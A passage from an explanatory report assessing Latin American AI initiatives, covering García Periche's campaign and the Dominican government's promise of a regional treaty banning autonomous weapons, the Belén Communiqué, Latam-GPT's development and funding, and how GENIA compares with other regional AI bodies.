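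The regional plans seem to have made the least progress. There is no sign that the foreign ministry created CLIC, and an international agency with half of Latin America as members would be easy to find. In its first three years, LATAM 4.0 produced no published list of members, joint project or regional strategy. In the public guide, OGTIC describes the regional pillar in general terms, as joint research and partnerships, and mentions neither CLIC nor LATAM 4.0. A large group of Latin American countries did launch an AI project together, Latam-GPT, but CENIA led it from Chile.

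There is also no sign that GENIA had a further role in ENIA. Abinader put the innovation cabinet in charge of carrying out the strategy, and the action plan doesn't list GENIA as responsible for or involved in any of its projects. OGTIC names CAF and BCIE when it acknowledges outside experts in the introduction to its guide.

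## The weapons treaty campaign and other regional AI bodies

García Periche also campaigns for a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons throughout Latin America. He calls the campaign "IA por la Vida" (AI for Life), and its guiding idea is that "no machine should have the final decision about who lives or dies". Governments in the region mostly agree that these weapons need international rules, and the Dominican government has promised to promote a ban much like his. But there is very little evidence that the campaign itself has been active.

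### "IA por la Vida"

The only known account of the campaign is two sentences in García Periche's University of Oxford profile. He writes that he is leading it and wants Latin America to be a pioneer in putting "life-enhancing AI" ahead of lethal automation. There is no sign of a draft treaty, a partner organisation, an event or a government that backs the campaign by name. He doesn't mention GENIA in connection with the campaign, so it is best treated as his own project, although GENIA may well support it.

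A draft text would matter because his principle leaves difficult cases open. The principle clearly rules out a drone that finds and kills a person by itself. It is less clear about software that proposes targets to an officer who has a few seconds to approve each one, since the officer makes the final decision but has no time to think. Diplomats usually try to close this gap by requiring "meaningful human control", though they disagree about how much control that means. The principle also doesn't seem to cover machines that attack only equipment, such as a system that shoots down incoming rockets.

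### The Dominican government's promise

President Abinader endorsed a similar idea at the launch of ENIA in October 2023. According to En Segundos, he said the government would exercise responsible leadership in the region through an international treaty to ban the use of AI as a weapon of war. In objective 1.2.5 of ENIA, OGTIC promised both a domestic ban and a Latin American treaty, which it listed as separate initiatives in the action plan. "AI as a weapon of war" is broader than autonomous weapons and could include software that only helps people choose targets, which García Periche's principle would allow.

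OGTIC took as its model the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, in which Latin American countries agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. Latin America was the first continent with a full treaty of this kind, but Africa has one too, so OGTIC is wrong to call Latin America the only one.

García Periche probably had some influence on objective 1.2.5, since he advised on ENIA and the proposal is so close to his own. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had suggested the idea before him. In *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas* (2020), the coalition cited the Tlatelolco precedent, noted that Central America became the first region free of anti-personnel mines in 2010, and asked Latin America and the Caribbean to lead the way to a ban on autonomous weapons.

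The government seems to have done little about the promise since. In a 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the Dominican Republic asked for a multilateral framework for autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and other new technologies, but did not call for a ban or a treaty. Its delegate spent more time on a new agreement with the chipmaker NVIDIA. One short speech is weak evidence of a change in policy, but the speech would have been a natural place to promote the treaty.

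There is no sign of the domestic ban either. At a discussion recorded in Universidad de los Andes' *Relatoría Sesión 13 Mesa Multiactor*, a Colombian professor, Gutiérrez, said Colombia was the only Latin American country with a bill specifically on lethal autonomous weapons. If he was right, the Dominican Congress had no such bill at the time.

### What the region's governments have asked for

Latin American governments had a common position before Abinader's speech. In February 2023, Costa Rica and a local non-profit, FUNPADEM, held the region's first intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons, according to Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. The meeting produced the Belén Communiqué, in which 33 states committed to work for the urgent negotiation of an international legal instrument (Moyes, 2023, *Latin American and Caribbean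 states lead the way towards a treaty*).

A month later, the leaders of the Ibero-American countries, which include Spain and Portugal, met in Santo Domingo and echoed the communiqué. In SEGIB's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), they agreed to promote negotiations on a legally binding instrument and to develop common positions. The Dominican Republic hosted this summit about seven months before it launched ENIA, so the government's interest in the policy can be explained without García Periche's campaign.

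Unlike García Periche, who wants a regional instrument, these governments asked for an international one. They also asked for "prohibitions and regulations", which would ban some weapons and restrict others, rather than a complete ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly supports binding rules that would prohibit the most dangerous autonomous weapons, but not all of them (ICRC, 2026).

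Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Moyes argues that the Belén Communiqué makes it normal for states to work on a treaty outside the Geneva forum, though he concedes that it doesn't set out a route to one.

### Would a regional ban help?

If the Geneva talks produce only voluntary rules, a regional treaty would let Latin American countries bind themselves anyway. There are a few other reasons to want one:

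- The Geneva forum works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A regional treaty needs only the countries that join it.
- Some Caribbean states aren't members of the Geneva forum. Moyes counts their inclusion among the benefits of the Belén process, and a regional treaty could include them too.
- Members could refuse to buy autonomous weapons or let foreign forces test them on their territory. In ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), delegations from the Global South are reported as warning that such weapons will probably be tested on their populations.
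- Members could agree to control exports and make possession a crime. The ICRC warns that criminal organisations could obtain these weapons, and in much of Latin America that is a more immediate danger than a war between states.

One objection to a Latin American ban is that it would not bind the countries that matter most. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic names India, Russia and the United States as consistent opponents of a new binding treaty, and a regional ban would not stop them from building autonomous weapons or using them elsewhere.

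The Treaty of Tlatelolco has an additional protocol in which the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. All five had ratified it by 1979. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar protocol, but the United States and Russia would be unlikely to sign while they oppose binding rules in Geneva.

A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium, but a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. A regional ban would therefore restrain its members and put pressure on others more than it would protect the region from foreign weapons. That may still be worthwhile, but it is a more modest aim than the comparison with Tlatelolco suggests.

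### Latam-GPT

The organisation that best fits GENIA's description of itself, as a regional research and development platform, is CENIA, the Chilean centre behind Latam-GPT.

*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) describes CENIA's model as a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from the US company Meta with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The developers continued its training on another 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in Spanish, Portuguese and English, much of it from Latin American sources. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch, because Llama already has general language skills. Meta had trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, so the Latin American stage added only about 2%.

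The collected data came to more than eight terabytes, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT: a Latin American AI to combat US-centric bias* (2026). That much text would normally yield well over a trillion tokens, so the developers probably filtered out most of it. Universities, libraries, foundations, government bodies and civil society groups supplied data and other contributions. AFP lists Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay among the countries involved. By October 2026 the project included about 60 institutions from 15 countries, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

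The first version of Latam-GPT cost only $550,000, most of it provided by CENIA and the development bank CAF. CENIA used Amazon's cloud for the initial training and planned to move later versions to a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile. According to bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*, the supercomputer was expected to be running by mid-2026. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to add $250,000 in credits for its Azure cloud, to be used by February 2027. TeleSemana notes that the model already ran on Azure, so the project has given the region more control over its data than over its computing.

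Alejandro Barros, a professor at the University of Chile, told AFP that Latam-GPT has "no chance" of competing with the major models on its budget. He is right about general ability, since the leading companies spend thousands of times as much. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's chief executive, told Bove (*Inteligencia artificial*, 2026) that he isn't trying to compete with other initiatives. The model could still be useful if it handles local language and institutions better than larger foreign models do. Digevo, a Chilean company, plans to use it for customer service, and several Chilean municipalities were testing it as a way to reduce school dropout, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025).

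There is some evidence that foreign models have gaps in their coverage of Latin American culture. Karmim and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to write more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the culture of 20 Latin American countries, and made a similar set about Spain. Every model they tested did better on Spain. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, answered 88.0% of the questions about Spain correctly and 81.5% of those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. The questions about Spain may have been easier, but the results support GENIA's complaint about poor representation better than anything in its letter to NIST.

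The same test gives less support to the idea that the region needs its own model. PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0% on the Latin American questions in Spanish, while a medium-sized general model from the French company Mistral scored 83.9%. Karmim and colleagues had no results yet for Latam-GPT. Comparing it with the original Llama model would be most useful, because that would show whether the extra training on regional data made a difference.

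Money and staff could be bigger problems for Latam-GPT than the quality of its first version. Brookings notes that models need constant updates, that many of the region's best researchers leave for better-paid jobs abroad, and that developers won't build on a model that few people use. President Gabriel Boric launched Latam-GPT in February 2026, a month before he left office, and CENIA was still signing agreements for it in October under the new government.

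### The AI index and the ministerial meetings

CENIA also produces the Latin American AI index with CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region. The index scores countries on AI infrastructure, skills and policies. In the 2025 edition, Chile came first with 70.6, followed by Brazil with 67.4 and Uruguay with 62.3, according to the IDB's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público*. It is a little awkward that a Chilean centre helps produce a ranking that Chile leads, although CEPAL's involvement provides some check. A new edition came out in 2026.

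The ministerial meetings on AI ethics are closer to the political cooperation that GENIA wants. At their first meeting, in Santiago in October 2023, ministers agreed on a declaration. They adopted a roadmap in Montevideo a year later and held their third summit in June 2026. For that summit, Globethics (2026) collected the views of 30 civil society and academic organisations from ten countries, as well as some regional and international groups. The Dominican government had promised in ENIA to participate actively in the regional AI ethics council promoted by CAF and UNESCO, which is a much easier commitment to keep than creating CLIC.

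### How GENIA compares

| | Legal mandate | Money | Countries | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIA | None; it is a private US company | No public figures | No member states | A letter to NIST |
| Latam-GPT | None across borders; institutions join voluntarily | $550,000 for the first version, plus $250,000 in cloud credits | About 15 | A language model |
| Latin American AI index | CEPAL is a UN body, but the scores bind nobody | No separate budget found | Scores countries but has no members | Rankings and reports |
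| Ministerial meetings | Ministers represent governments, but their declarations aren't binding | No separate budget found | Latin American and Caribbean states | Declarations and a roadmap |

GENIA has no legal mandate, and the other regional AI bodies can't force a country to do anything either. The main difference is that the others have institutions behind them and have published work that people can use or criticise. LATAM 4.0 was meant to give GENIA a coalition of this kind, but there is no sign that it has.

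GENIA has no known role in any of the three efforts. AFP and Brookings don't mention it in their accounts of Latam-GPT, but they name only a few of the participating institutions, so GENIA could still have contributed data or advice. García Periche could also have influenced officials in private, which public documents would rarely show.

The Dominican Republic isn't among the eight countries that AFP lists for Latam-GPT, but that list covers only about half of the participants. Institutions can join by contributing data or expertise to CENIA, so a Dominican university or public agency could take part without going through GENIA, LATAM 4.0 or a new international agency.
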